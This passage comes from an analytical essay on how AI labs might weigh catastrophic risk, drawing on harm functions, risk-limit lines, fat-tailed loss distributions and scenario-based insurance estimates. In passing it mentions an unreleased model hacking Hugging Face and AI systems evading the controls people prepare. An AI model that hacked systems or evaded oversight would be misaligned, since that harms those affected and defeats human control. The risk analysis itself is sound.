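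Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that these two aims conflict whenever people's risks are independent. If two people have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of dying, the expected number of deaths is p₁ + p₂, and the probability that both die is p₁p₂. When the sum is 20%, giving each person a 10% risk creates a 1% chance that both die. If one person bears the whole 20%, that chance is zero. For any fixed sum, making the risks more equal makes it more likely that both die. In larger groups, the variance of the number of deaths is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which, for a fixed expected number of deaths, is also greatest when everyone bears the same risk.

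The conflict can disappear if risks are not independent. In the earlier example where heads saves one person and tails saves the other, each has the same chance of living and exactly one dies. Hammerton's participants could similarly have avoided unfairness by drawing lots to choose whom to sacrifice. But many people would still object, because the outcomes would be unequal. Outcomes are completely equal only if everyone dies or nobody does, so people who care most about equal outcomes have a reason to prefer the more catastrophic option.

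A lab that stages a release faces a version of Keeney's conflict. Releasing the model to a few users first limits the damage from a flaw, but those users bear more risk than people who get the model after the lab has fixed its worst flaws. This may be fair if the early users are volunteers who also benefit first, but it is harder to defend if the early harm falls on people who never agreed to take part.

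### Numbers too large to feel

Another explanation for catastrophe acceptance is that people react less and less to each additional death. In four experiments, *The Risks We Dread* asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how afraid they would be of a danger that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. The danger was a disease in two experiments, poisonous fumes in one and an earthquake in one. People were more afraid of 100 deaths than of 10, but their fear did not differ significantly between 100 and 1,000. In the first experiment, average fear rose by 1.4 points between 10 and 100 deaths, then fell by 0.04 between 100 and 1,000. Each participant saw only one of the three numbers, so the results don't show that anyone considered 1,000 deaths no worse than 100.

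Psychologists call this effect psychophysical numbing. It may explain what worries Sunstein about three problems that he described in 2007:

- a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die
- a 50% chance that 400 people will die
- a certainty that 200 people will die

Each problem has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein thinks harm on this scale is convex, so he would give priority to the first problem, but he fears that governments would often put it last. The table shows how much the choice of harm function matters, with the harm from 200 certain deaths set at 1.

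| Harm function | 200 million deaths, one in a million | 400 deaths, 50% | 200 deaths, certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to the power 0.84 (Rheinberger's estimate) | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1 |
| x (linear) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x² | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 |

The three functions give similar results for the second problem, since 400 is close to 200, but their results for the first differ by a factor of about nine million. A small error in an exponent estimated from minor accidents therefore becomes an enormous error when a regulator applies that exponent to a global catastrophe.

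The main limitation of the surveys for decisions about AI is their scale. Rheinberger and Treich point out that most of the problems involve fewer than 1,000 people. The choices are also hypothetical, since researchers can't make participants' choices kill anyone. And the surveys ask ordinary people to act as a government, usually while ignoring what each option would cost. Experiments with real money avoid the problem of hypothetical choices. In one, Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that strikes individuals separately than against one that strikes everybody together, so people seem to mind losses less if others share them. But a shared loss of money is very different from an accident that kills many people.

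### What the public thinks about AI risk

Many Americans want AI companies to be more cautious, according to a September 2026 poll of 2,064 adults for the news site Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% thought AI was good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. On the question closest to one about acceptable risk, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, and 37% would accept the risk to keep the country in the lead, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

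Other polls have similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold that view, while only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development, not stop it.

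These answers don't show that people treat harm as convex. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Anyone who believes this has a good reason to want a pause even if harm is linear. A lab also can't get a threshold for p from these answers, because somebody who supports a pause at a "moderate" risk might accept a risk of 1%, or only one in a million.

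People may also not act on their fears. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI would likely drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. This could be numbing, or these voters might doubt that their vote would affect AI.

### Limits on the frequency of large accidents

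Some safety regulators have built a view about large losses into their rules. An FN curve shows, for every number of deaths N, the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage. Regulators draw a limit line on the same graph and reject a plant if any part of its curve is above the line. The limit usually has the form:

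F(N) = C/Nᵅ

Here C sets how strict the limit is, and α sets how much stricter it gets as accidents get larger. Both axes are logarithmic, so the limit is a straight line with a slope of −α. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if the slope is −1, and a hundred times rarer if it is −2.

The Dutch limit for hazardous plants is 10⁻³/N² per installation per year, so its slope is −2. According to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, the government developed it for liquefied petroleum gas stations and later applied it to all major hazardous sites. The table compares the Dutch limit with a line of slope −1 that gives the same limit for ten deaths.

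| Deaths in one accident, at least | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 (Dutch limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

For a plant that can have only one kind of accident, α is equivalent to the exponent in a harm function. With a slope of −1, the regulator limits N × F, which is the expected number of deaths, so harm is linear. With a slope of −2, the regulator limits N² × F, so one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as a million accidents that kill one person each. On Rheinberger's curve, the same accident would count as much as only 331 single-death accidents. A regulator following most of the surveys would choose a slope flatter than −1.

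Of the two AI models compared at the start, one has a 2% chance of causing $2 billion in damage and the other has a 0.1% chance of causing $40 billion. Both lie on a line of slope −1, because the second model's damage is twenty times as large and twenty times less likely. On a line of slope −2 through the first model, the larger damage would have to be 400 times less likely, a probability of 0.005%.

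Regulators have often justified steep lines by appealing to public opinion. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seem to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* similarly argues that many small accidents can go largely unnoticed, while one with many deaths "can shock a nation". The surveys mostly contradict the claim that people want regulators to prioritize large accidents. But shock can itself have effects, such as panic or a loss of trust in government, which a regulator could count as part of the damage without assuming that deaths matter more when they happen together.

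The Netherlands also limits individual risk, the yearly probability that someone who is always at a given place will die in an accident there. Authorities refuse permits that would put vulnerable buildings where this risk is above one in a million. Neither limit can replace the other, because the individual limit protects people from bearing an unfair share of the risk, while the FN limit protects against catastrophe. If 1,000 people live near a plant and one explosion would kill them all, an explosion risk of one in two million per year satisfies the individual limit but is 500 times higher than the FN limit allows.

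British research has favoured putting a price on each death. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports three studies for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In one, 78 people compared small increases in the risk of dying in different ways. They dreaded train accidents and fires in public places more than some other causes of death, but the low chance of dying in these ways roughly cancelled out the dread. The study therefore recommends the same value for preventing any of the deaths it considered, £1.38 million in 2004 prices, so harm rises linearly with the number of deaths.

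The British report also explains why survey answers about large accidents may depend on the role people adopt. The scale of an accident may matter to people when they think as citizens, but less when they think about their own safety. A train passenger with a one-in-a-million chance of dying is in no more danger if the accident would also kill the other passengers.

Regulators can also combine a price with a limit. Those that set limits usually reject intolerable options first, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Using a price has the advantage of accounting for the cost of preventing a death. The Dutch limit applies to very different sites, even though reducing risk is much more expensive at some than at others. Dutch policy was also inconsistent across hazards when *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* appeared, since the country's flood standards rested largely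 on cost-benefit analysis.

### The objection to limit lines

Evans and Verlander (1997) showed that judging risks by a limit line is a minimax rule. For each option, the regulator finds the maximum of F(N)Nᵅ/C, which occurs where the FN curve is highest relative to the line, and then chooses the option with the smallest maximum. The rest of the curve makes no difference, so the regulator can reject a safer plant and allow a more dangerous one.

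Suppose that plant P can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people, while plant Q can have accidents that kill 10 or 100. Under the Dutch limit, the results over ten million years are:

| | Dutch limit | Plant P | Plant Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with at least 10 deaths | 100 | 1.2 | 90.9 |
| Accidents with at least 100 deaths | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Expected deaths | None set | 120 | 990 |
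| Expected harm if h(x) = x² | None set | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Decision | | Reject | Allow |

Plant Q has more than eight times the expected deaths of plant P, and it is also worse if harm grows with the square of the number of deaths. The regulator still allows plant Q because it stays just under the line everywhere, whereas plant P crosses the line at one end. A steep line therefore isn't equivalent to a convex harm function when a plant can have accidents of different sizes.

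A regulator could avoid this problem by adding up the expected harm from all possible accidents and limiting the total. With h(x) = x² and a limit of 15,000, it would allow P and reject Q. This requires a probability for each size of accident, and Bedford (2013) objects that regulators can't get these for very rare events from the frequency of past accidents. Limit lines need similar information, however. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* notes that risk estimates for rare industrial accidents can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineers' judgement. The Dutch government responded by requiring everyone to use the same model, which makes decisions consistent even if the estimates are inaccurate.

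Both difficulties would be worse for AI, which has no long record of large accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists FN diagrams as one way to express a risk limit, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that limits for the most advanced models mostly concern what a model can do.

A limit on each installation doesn't control the total risk. The Dutch limit allows each plant an average of one accident with at least 100 deaths every ten million years. If 1,000 plants each just meet that limit, the country can expect one such accident every 10,000 years. A limit on each AI model would also fail to control the total risk.

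### Whether public preferences should decide

The best argument for following public preferences is that the public bears the risk. People who would die in an accident seem to have a better claim to decide how much it matters than engineers who set a limit on a graph. Rheinberger and Treich also doubt that the intuitions of philosophers and economists are a good guide to collective decisions.

A regulator can follow the public's preferences only if they are stable, and the disease problem shows that people can reverse their choice when only the description changes. Olivola and Sagara (2009) changed people's answers to the same problem by first showing them different sets of death tolls from other events. A lab that asked the public whether to release a model could probably influence the answer by describing either the lives the model would save or the deaths it might cause.

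Whether a regulator should respect a preference also depends on the reasons behind it. If people choose to share a risk because they don't want to doom anybody in particular, a regulator has good reason to respect that. There is less reason to respect numbing, because few people would defend it after noticing it in themselves. Somebody who feels no more afraid of 1,000 deaths than of 100 would still presumably want a rescue team to save the other 900. Blame may be another reason. Rheinberger's participants said that planners should be accountable for many small accidents, but explained rare large ones as random events. This view about responsibility would be a bad reason for a lab to worry less about a disaster that it could have prevented.

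A regulator who adopts people's preferences must also decide whether to adopt their view of probability. *The Cost of Risk Aversion* (Prevaes, 2023) reports a Dutch survey about floods in which people became less sensitive to each further unit of loss, so their harm function was concave. They also overestimated small probabilities and treated all those below one in a hundred as largely the same. When Prevaes used these preferences to recalculate Dutch flood standards, the best probability of flooding was generally about ten times lower than before, mainly because of how people weighted probabilities. The extra protection would cost each resident about €37 a year. Adopting all of these preferences therefore leads to more caution, although the concave harm function alone would lead to less.

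This spending is hard to justify if the only reason for it is that people can't tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk. Sunstein has argued that governments already overspend on unlikely dangers because politicians respond to exaggerated public fears. But the judge Richard Posner observed that policymakers do far less about potential catastrophes than about ordinary risks. Rheinberger and Treich think both can be right, since people may overestimate rare but familiar dangers, such as plane crashes, and ignore even rarer ones.

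Regulators also can't use people's preferences about deaths to work out what else a catastrophe would destroy. A participant who compares one accident that kills 300 people with 300 separate deaths can reasonably assume that hospitals, courts and farms will keep working in both cases. This assumption would be wrong if 200 million people died. Sunstein's view of that case therefore doesn't conflict with surveys in which people accept small catastrophes.

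Posner estimated the benefit of preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion by multiplying a future population of 12 billion by $28 million per life. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per life when Rheinberger and Treich wrote, and Posner chose a higher figure to reflect the horror of extinction. Others have argued that even his total is much too small. It also leaves out future generations, and surveys about accidents cannot determine how much their lives should count.

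## What is known about the size of possible harms

The surveys and limit lines in the previous section take the number of deaths in an accident as given. But a lab deciding whether to release a model has to estimate how bad a failure could be, and it has very few large AI disasters to learn from. How much it needs to know about the worst outcomes depends on its harm function.

### How fat tails interact with convex harm

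The standard example of a fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. If the lowest possible severity is 1, the probability that a failure's severity is above x is:

P(X > x) = 1/xᵅ

A smaller exponent α means a fatter tail. If α is 1.5, about one failure in 32 has a severity above 10, one in 1,000 is above 100, and one in a million is above 10,000.

If the severity x of a failure follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail exponent α, and harm is h(x) = xᵏ, then expected harm is α/(α − k) when α is greater than k, and infinite otherwise. Each tenfold increase in severity multiplies harm by 10ᵏ and divides the probability of reaching that severity by 10ᵅ, so expected harm is finite only if the probability falls faster than the harm rises. With α at 1.5, expected harm is 3 if harm is linear in severity and infinite if harm grows with the square of severity. The squared case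 is an extreme example of Jensen's inequality, because the spread in severity adds an unlimited amount to expected harm.

Severity has an upper limit because the world has a finite number of people and a finite amount of money. The table shows the expected harm of a failure if outcomes above a certain severity are impossible.

| Harm function | Worst severity 10,000 | Worst severity 1 million | No limit |
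|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x | 2.97 | 3.00 | 3 |
| x to the power 1.5 | 13.8 | 20.7 | Infinite |
| x² | 297 | 2,997 | Infinite |

Raising the limit on severity from 10,000 to a million barely changes expected harm if harm is linear in severity, but multiplies it by ten if harm grows with the square of severity. In the second case, a lab would have to cut the probability of failure by 90% to offset the increase. Only one failure in a million falls between the two limits, so the lab is unlikely to observe one before it has to decide.

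A fat tail doesn't determine how much the worst outcomes matter. If α were 0.8, average severity would be infinite, but the average of the square root of severity would be only about 2.7.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, suggests a way to check whether very rare events affect the best policy. Suppose a planner must decide how far from an earthquake fault people may build. The planner first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then lowers the threshold to 0.1%, 0.01%, and so on. If the best distance stays near 100 metres, the planner can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best policy, which Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance. A lab can run the same check by repeating its analysis with a higher limit on severity and seeing whether its decision changes.

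### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that for some risks no amount of data can make the tail thin enough to ignore. In his model, consumption per person is 1 today and C in the distant future, after subtracting the damage from global warming. He asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. Without discounting, the answer is the average of 1/Cᵞ, where γ is relative risk aversion. An extra unit is worth most to people who have almost nothing, so the average depends heavily on the worst outcomes.

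Suppose that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve. If people know the curve's standard deviation, the average is finite. In practice they have to estimate the standard deviation from limited observations, and they should allow for the chance that the true figure is much larger. The result is Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same as the bell curve in the middle but has a fatter tail. On a bell curve, the chance of a result at least ten standard deviations below the mean is about one in 10²³. On Student's t, it is about one in 1.3 million if people estimated the standard deviation from ten observations, and about one in 20 quadrillion if they used 100, which is still millions of times the bell curve's figure.

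More data make the tail thinner, but never as thin as the bell curve's. As the logarithm of C becomes more negative, its probability shrinks like a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite however many observations people have. Taleb and colleagues similarly point out that doubts about a model matter much more when tails are fat. With a thin tail, allowing for such doubts might raise the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, which is still negligible.

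To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from the value people place on avoiding the end of civilisation. If γ is 2 and this value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption in the worst case is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today. If the value is 1,000 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 0.1%, and the extra unit is worth about a million times as much. Under the dismal theorem, the amount that people should give up now grows without limit as the value of avoiding the end of civilisation does, however much data they have.

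Weitzman accepts that any minimum removes the infinity, but argues that the finite answer then depends on a number that nobody knows well. He allows one exception, when people have strong reasons in advance to believe that total damage is limited, for example because a risk affects only a small part of society's wealth. Many AI failures meet this condition, though a pandemic started with a model's help might not.

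The theorem also matters for choosing between precautionary decision rules. Weitzman argues that ordinary expected utility can explain why people dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones, because not knowing the spread of outcomes fattens the tail of the probability distribution. If he is right, a lab facing an open-ended catastrophe may not need a special rule for ambiguity, such as maxmin expected utility.

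### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), arguing that many kinds of uncertainty don't meet the theorem's conditions. His 2010 paper makes this more precise with a simpler model. Let x be the number of times poorer people become, so that x is 10 if they lose 90% of their consumption. With relative risk aversion γ above 1, welfare loss grows in proportion to x to the power γ − 1 when x is large. If x has a Pareto tail with exponent α, expected welfare loss is infinite only if γ is at least 1 + α. This is the same condition as before, with k equal to γ − 1. An infinite expected loss therefore requires both a fat tail and very risk-averse people.

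Nordhaus also objects to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose an asteroid might destroy the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Weitzman's utility function implies that people should pay this even if the probability of a collision were 1 divided by a number with a million digits. Nordhaus thinks societies do, and should, tolerate a tiny probability of zero consumption when preventing it is ruinously expensive.

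Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, makes a similar objection. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, its average is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one. A limit on harm can have the same effect. For example, the Pareto distribution above, with α at 1.5, has the same average severity, 3, as a thin-tailed exponential distribution with a mean of 3. If harm is the square of severity, with no limit, expected harm is 18 for the exponential and infinite for the Pareto. But if harm stops rising once severity reaches 10, expected harm is about 15.2 for the exponential and 9.6 for the Pareto. The thin-tailed risk is then worse because moderately severe outcomes are more likely under it, and outcomes above 10 do no more harm than an outcome of 10.

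Other critics accept the infinity but deny that it matters for policy. They argue that if the first extra unit of guaranteed future consumption is infinitely valuable, people should guarantee some, but the next unit then has only a finite value. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that this works only if people can guarantee future consumption. Cutting emissions doesn't guarantee any, because severe warming remains possible. A lab's safeguards have the same weakness if they make a catastrophe less likely but leave the tail of its severity as fat as before.

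Millner calculates when the problem survives a policy. Suppose that economic damage grows with temperature to the power b, and that the temperature rise has a Pareto tail with exponent α. In the notation used here, his condition for a finite result is:

α > b(γ − 1)

The steepness of damage (b) and the curvature of welfare (γ) multiply each other, so harm can rise very steeply even if neither is extreme. In one of Millner's examples, where α is 1 and b is 2, the result is finite only if γ is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper estimate of damage, where b is about 6.7, γ must be below 1.15. For a lab, the same effect could arise with a cyberattack. If the attack's economic damage grows with the square of the number of computers it disables, and welfare loss grows with the square of economic damage, then welfare loss grows with the fourth power of the number of computers.

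Nordhaus makes a better argument about policy, which is that the worst outcomes, however large, have no bearing on whether to adopt a policy that can't prevent them. For this reason, the harm from ruin cancelled out of Tan's model of an AI race, where ruin was equally likely whoever deployed first. A lab should therefore look at how a release changes the tail, not only at how fat it is.

Millner finds the objections to Weitzman's utility function the most convincing. He shows that a more general family of utility functions gives finite results even with fat tails, and can make the best policy fairly insensitive to those tails. But choosing such a function means deciding how bad a catastrophe is for society, which he regards as an ethical and empirical question that climate economists have neglected. Asking individuals for their preferences may not settle the question, because some ways of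 combining those preferences make an outcome infinitely bad for society even if no individual regards it that way. This happens because the result depends on the most risk-averse people, however few they are.

Millner also points out that Weitzman and his critics implicitly measure average welfare and ignore changes in population. By that measure, a pandemic that killed half the people at every level of income and left the survivors no poorer would do no harm. This omission is more serious for AI than for most economic risks, because the worst outcomes that labs worry about are deaths. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below a fixed level. It gives catastrophes less weight than Weitzman's approach does, but still counts the people who die.

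Together, the replies show that expected harm need not be infinite, but they don't make it easy to estimate. A lab that sets an upper limit on harm has to justify the limit, and with a fat tail and convex harm, its decision may depend almost entirely on that limit.

### What past disasters show about the tail

Nordhaus also tested whether real disasters have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. Using data from 188 countries for 1950 to 2007, he measured how much output per person changed over ten-year periods, which gave him 6,543 overlapping observations. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the periods, and by more than 50% in 1.1%. Most of the largest declines came from wars or swings in commodity prices. Nordhaus also looked at 25 of the largest natural disasters in those years. Only one, in Iran, coincided with one of the largest economic declines, and he attributes that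 decline to the revolution.

He then fitted Pareto tails to these declines and to a second dataset, which covers about a century of consumption in 24 relatively developed countries.

| Sample | Estimated exponent, with standard error |
|---|---|
| Declines of more than 15%, 188 countries | 4.22 ± 0.16 |
| Declines of more than 70%, 188 countries | 2.36 ± 0.75 |
| 30 largest declines over periods of 5 to 25 years, 188 countries | 2.31 ± 0.43 |
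| 50 largest declines, 24 countries | 3.87 ± 0.55 |

Nordhaus concludes that the tail is too thin for the dismal theorem. With an exponent of 3, he calculates, the theorem would require a relative risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But that is the threshold for an infinite expected welfare loss. Weitzman's own measure, the value of an extra unit of consumption, becomes infinite once risk aversion reaches the exponent. Weitzman considers a risk aversion of 2 plausible, and the exponent estimated from the worst declines, 2.36, is less than half a standard error above that. Nordhaus also warns that his standard errors are too small because the periods overlap, and the most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia.

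The choice of exponent strongly affects the estimated probability of losses worse than any that have already happened. If a country has lost at least 70% of its output, the chance that the loss is at least 99% is about one in 1.7 million with an exponent of 4.22 and one in 3,100 with an exponent of 2.36. Lowering the second exponent by one standard error, to 1.61, raises the chance to one in 240. The 4.22 estimate comes mainly from moderate declines, so using it for the worst ones assumes that they follow the same pattern, which the 2.36 estimate gives some reason to doubt.

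A lab can use these data to help estimate how severe wars and other upheavals that AI might make more likely would be, but not the probability that an AI model will cause one. The data also describe countries that collapsed while most of the world did not, so survivors could trade, receive aid or leave. The distribution for disasters that struck every country at once might have a fatter tail. A lab would also need separate exponents for pandemics, cyberattacks and terrorist attacks, because a disease, unlike a bomb, can spread from one victim to the next.

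There is relatively little research on even ordinary losses from cyberattacks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 review of cyber-insurance methods, which found that relatively few studies had used real data to analyse how severe losses are. Insurers mostly correct their models as claims come in, so they learn about a large loss only after it happens.

### Why incident records can't show the tail

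Records of AI incidents can help a lab estimate how often models give dangerous advice, leak data or delete files, and how much damage this usually does. A single serious incident, such as an unreleased model's hack of Hugging Face, can also prove that a kind of failure is possible. But past incidents don't show how much worse the next one could be.

Suppose that a lab has a complete and accurate record of 1,000 incidents whose severity follows the Pareto distribution with α at 1.5. There is a 37% chance that none has a severity above 100. If harm is linear, outcomes above 100 account for about 10% of expected harm, so the record is still a reasonable guide. If harm grows with the square of severity and the worst possible severity is a million, outcomes above 100 account for 99% of expected harm. The lab could then have no data on the incidents that account for nearly all of its expected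 harm.

The absence of catastrophes is also weak evidence about their probability. If catastrophes happened at random at an average rate of one every ten years, there would be a 37% chance of a decade without any. Even at an average rate of three every ten years, the chance would be 5%. Most labs have been releasing powerful models for much less than ten years.

These calculations assume that the future resembles the past. Carpenter and colleagues warn against assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which Taleb has called the Lucretius problem. They note that AI could make the worst outcomes more severe over time, or very bad ones more common. A lab may therefore misjudge the possible harms of a stronger model even if it has a complete record of incidents from weaker ones.

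Experiments can help estimate probability when records are inadequate. In a 2024 RAND exercise that Carpenter and colleagues describe, teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The result applies to the models of that time, which were far weaker than those of 2026. The exercise also tested only whether AI helped attackers, so it doesn't show how many people a successful attack would kill. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have settled on a deadlier weapon.

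### Forecasts of both likelihood and severity

Experts can give estimates for events that have never happened, but a lab needs their probabilities for more than one level of damage to tell how fat the tail is. Suppose two forecasters agree that a release has a 1% chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage. One puts the chance of more than $10 billion at 0.1%, and the other at 0.01%. If each tail follows a Pareto distribution, the exponents are 1 and 2. The first forecaster's chance of more than $1 trillion in damage is then one in 100,000, and the second's is one in 100 million.

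Weitzman's estimates for global warming show how much such a tail can depend on what the forecaster includes. From 22 published studies, he first estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 7°C, and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. These figures imply a tail exponent of about 4.5. He then allowed for further gases that warming might release from soils and the seabed, and raised his estimates to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, which lowered the exponent to about 2.3. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". AI forecasters could make the tail look much too thin if they leave out a similar feedback, such as one failure setting off others.

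Nordhaus objects to how Weitzman combined the studies. Weitzman took the level of warming that each study gave only a 5% chance of exceeding, then averaged those levels. But a weak study can have a very high figure just because it has little data. In Nordhaus's example, one group has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Averaging the two groups' upper estimates gives about 0.36, while combining their data gives an upper estimate of about 0.02. A lab that averages experts' worst-case figures could overestimate the chance of extreme harm in the same way.

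But Nordhaus accepts that averaging is right if all the studies use exactly the same data. Many experts on AI risk rely on the same test results and arguments, so their forecasts are closer to that case than 22 independent studies would be. If a lab treats 20 such forecasts as independent, it will be too confident in the combined answer. The lab should ask each expert for probabilities at several levels of severity, and for the evidence behind them, to tell which forecasts add information.

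### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues propose a more systematic way to obtain these estimates. One group writes detailed accounts of catastrophes that haven't happened, and insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, judge how likely each one is and how much it would cost. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurer, combines and publishes the results. The groups then repeat the process with new scenarios and update their estimates after real events.

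American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme asks them to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. Given the date, street corner and wind direction, insurers estimate property damage, lost business income and claims from injured workers. No such attack has happened, but insurers can use their own records of buildings and employees to work out what they would owe. The exercise mainly produces estimates of the size of the loss, so it informs severity and not p, whereas Carpenter and colleagues would ask underwriters to estimate both.

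Their model of the losses is a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of λ per year, and their losses have mean ξ and standard deviation σ, then the expected loss per year is λξ and the variance of the yearly loss is λ(σ² + ξ²).

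Suppose underwriters think a certain kind of attack will happen once a century on average, with an average loss of $5 billion and a standard deviation of $10 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year, but the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $1.1 billion, more than 20 times as large. The chance of no loss over ten years is 90%, so an analyst who relied on a ten-year loss record would probably put the expected loss at zero.

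If the harm from each attack is the square of its cost, Z, then expected harm per year equals the variance of annual losses: the expected number of attacks per year, λ, times the average of Z². A lab can therefore use underwriters' estimates of the average loss and its variance to calculate expected harm under either a linear or a quadratic harm function. Those estimates don't determine which function the lab should use, and Carpenter and colleagues assume a risk-neutral decision-maker throughout.

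In the model, an analyst who notices only a fraction π of the imaginable risks without writing scenarios underestimates expected loss by (1 − π)λξ. If π is 40%, the analyst would estimate the expected loss in the example at $20 million instead of $50 million. Carpenter and colleagues expect the first rounds of scenarios to help most, because other people gradually come to notice some of the same risks.

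Keeping the writers and underwriters separate guards against frightening but implausible stories, because an underwriter can judge a writer's story about the end of the world to be almost impossible. This doesn't work if the underwriters are frightened too. One greatly exaggerated estimate could then persuade a regulator to ban a technology, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to average it with. The separation also can't correct mistakes both groups make, such as overlooking a whole class of attacks.

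Describing an attack in separate steps also shows readers where somebody might have stopped it. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an attack in which a terrorist uses AI to design a poison and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated carriages. Somebody might have stopped it, for instance, by detecting the terrorist's requests to the AI model or by watching laboratories that hold the ingredients. A lab could ask underwriters to price the same scenario with and without its planned release. The difference is the part of the expected loss that the lab should consider when deciding whether to go ahead with the release.

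The method has important limits. It treats attacks as independent, but they often come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness. Damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport. Publishing scenarios might give criminals ideas, and an AI system trying to evade control could avoid the actions that people have prepared for. People will also fail to imagine some risks, so the total estimates only the ones they have thought of.

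Carpenter and colleagues' treatment of the tail is a more basic weakness. They assume losses have a finite average and a moment-generating function, a mathematical summary that exists only if extreme losses become rare quickly enough. Weitzman defines a fat tail as one for which this function is infinite, so Carpenter and colleagues' formulas exclude fat tails in his sense. Their expected loss is still correct for a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, but the variance would be infinite. Underwriters should therefore report the probability of exceeding several levels of loss as well as an average. Carpenter and colleagues describe how to produce such estimates for AI but do not provide any.

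### Catastrophes and permanent losses

Deaths and dollars may not distinguish a catastrophe that people recover from and one that they don't. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, identify three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that nobody can ever reverse, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. They separate the probability of a catastrophe, p_cat, from the probability Q of avoiding all three outcomes if it happens. The probability of a permanent outcome is then:

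p_cat × (1 − Q) + the probability of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe

The last term covers cases in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back, without any disaster. For illustration, if p_cat is 2%, Q is 95% and the last term is 0.2%, the total is 0.3%. Two-thirds of that total comes from these gradual handovers, which a search for disasters would miss.

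Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates, but their analysis shows what evidence each step requires. A demonstration that AI could shut down power grids supports a higher p_cat, but it doesn't show that every survivor would die, since people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Evidence that a collapse would last a long time also doesn't prove that it would be permanent. Anyone who claims that a disaster would end humanity has to explain why nobody could survive it or rebuild.

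The three outcomes can overlap, so a lab shouldn't multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. If people have a 95% chance of avoiding each one after a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all three could be from 85% to 95%.

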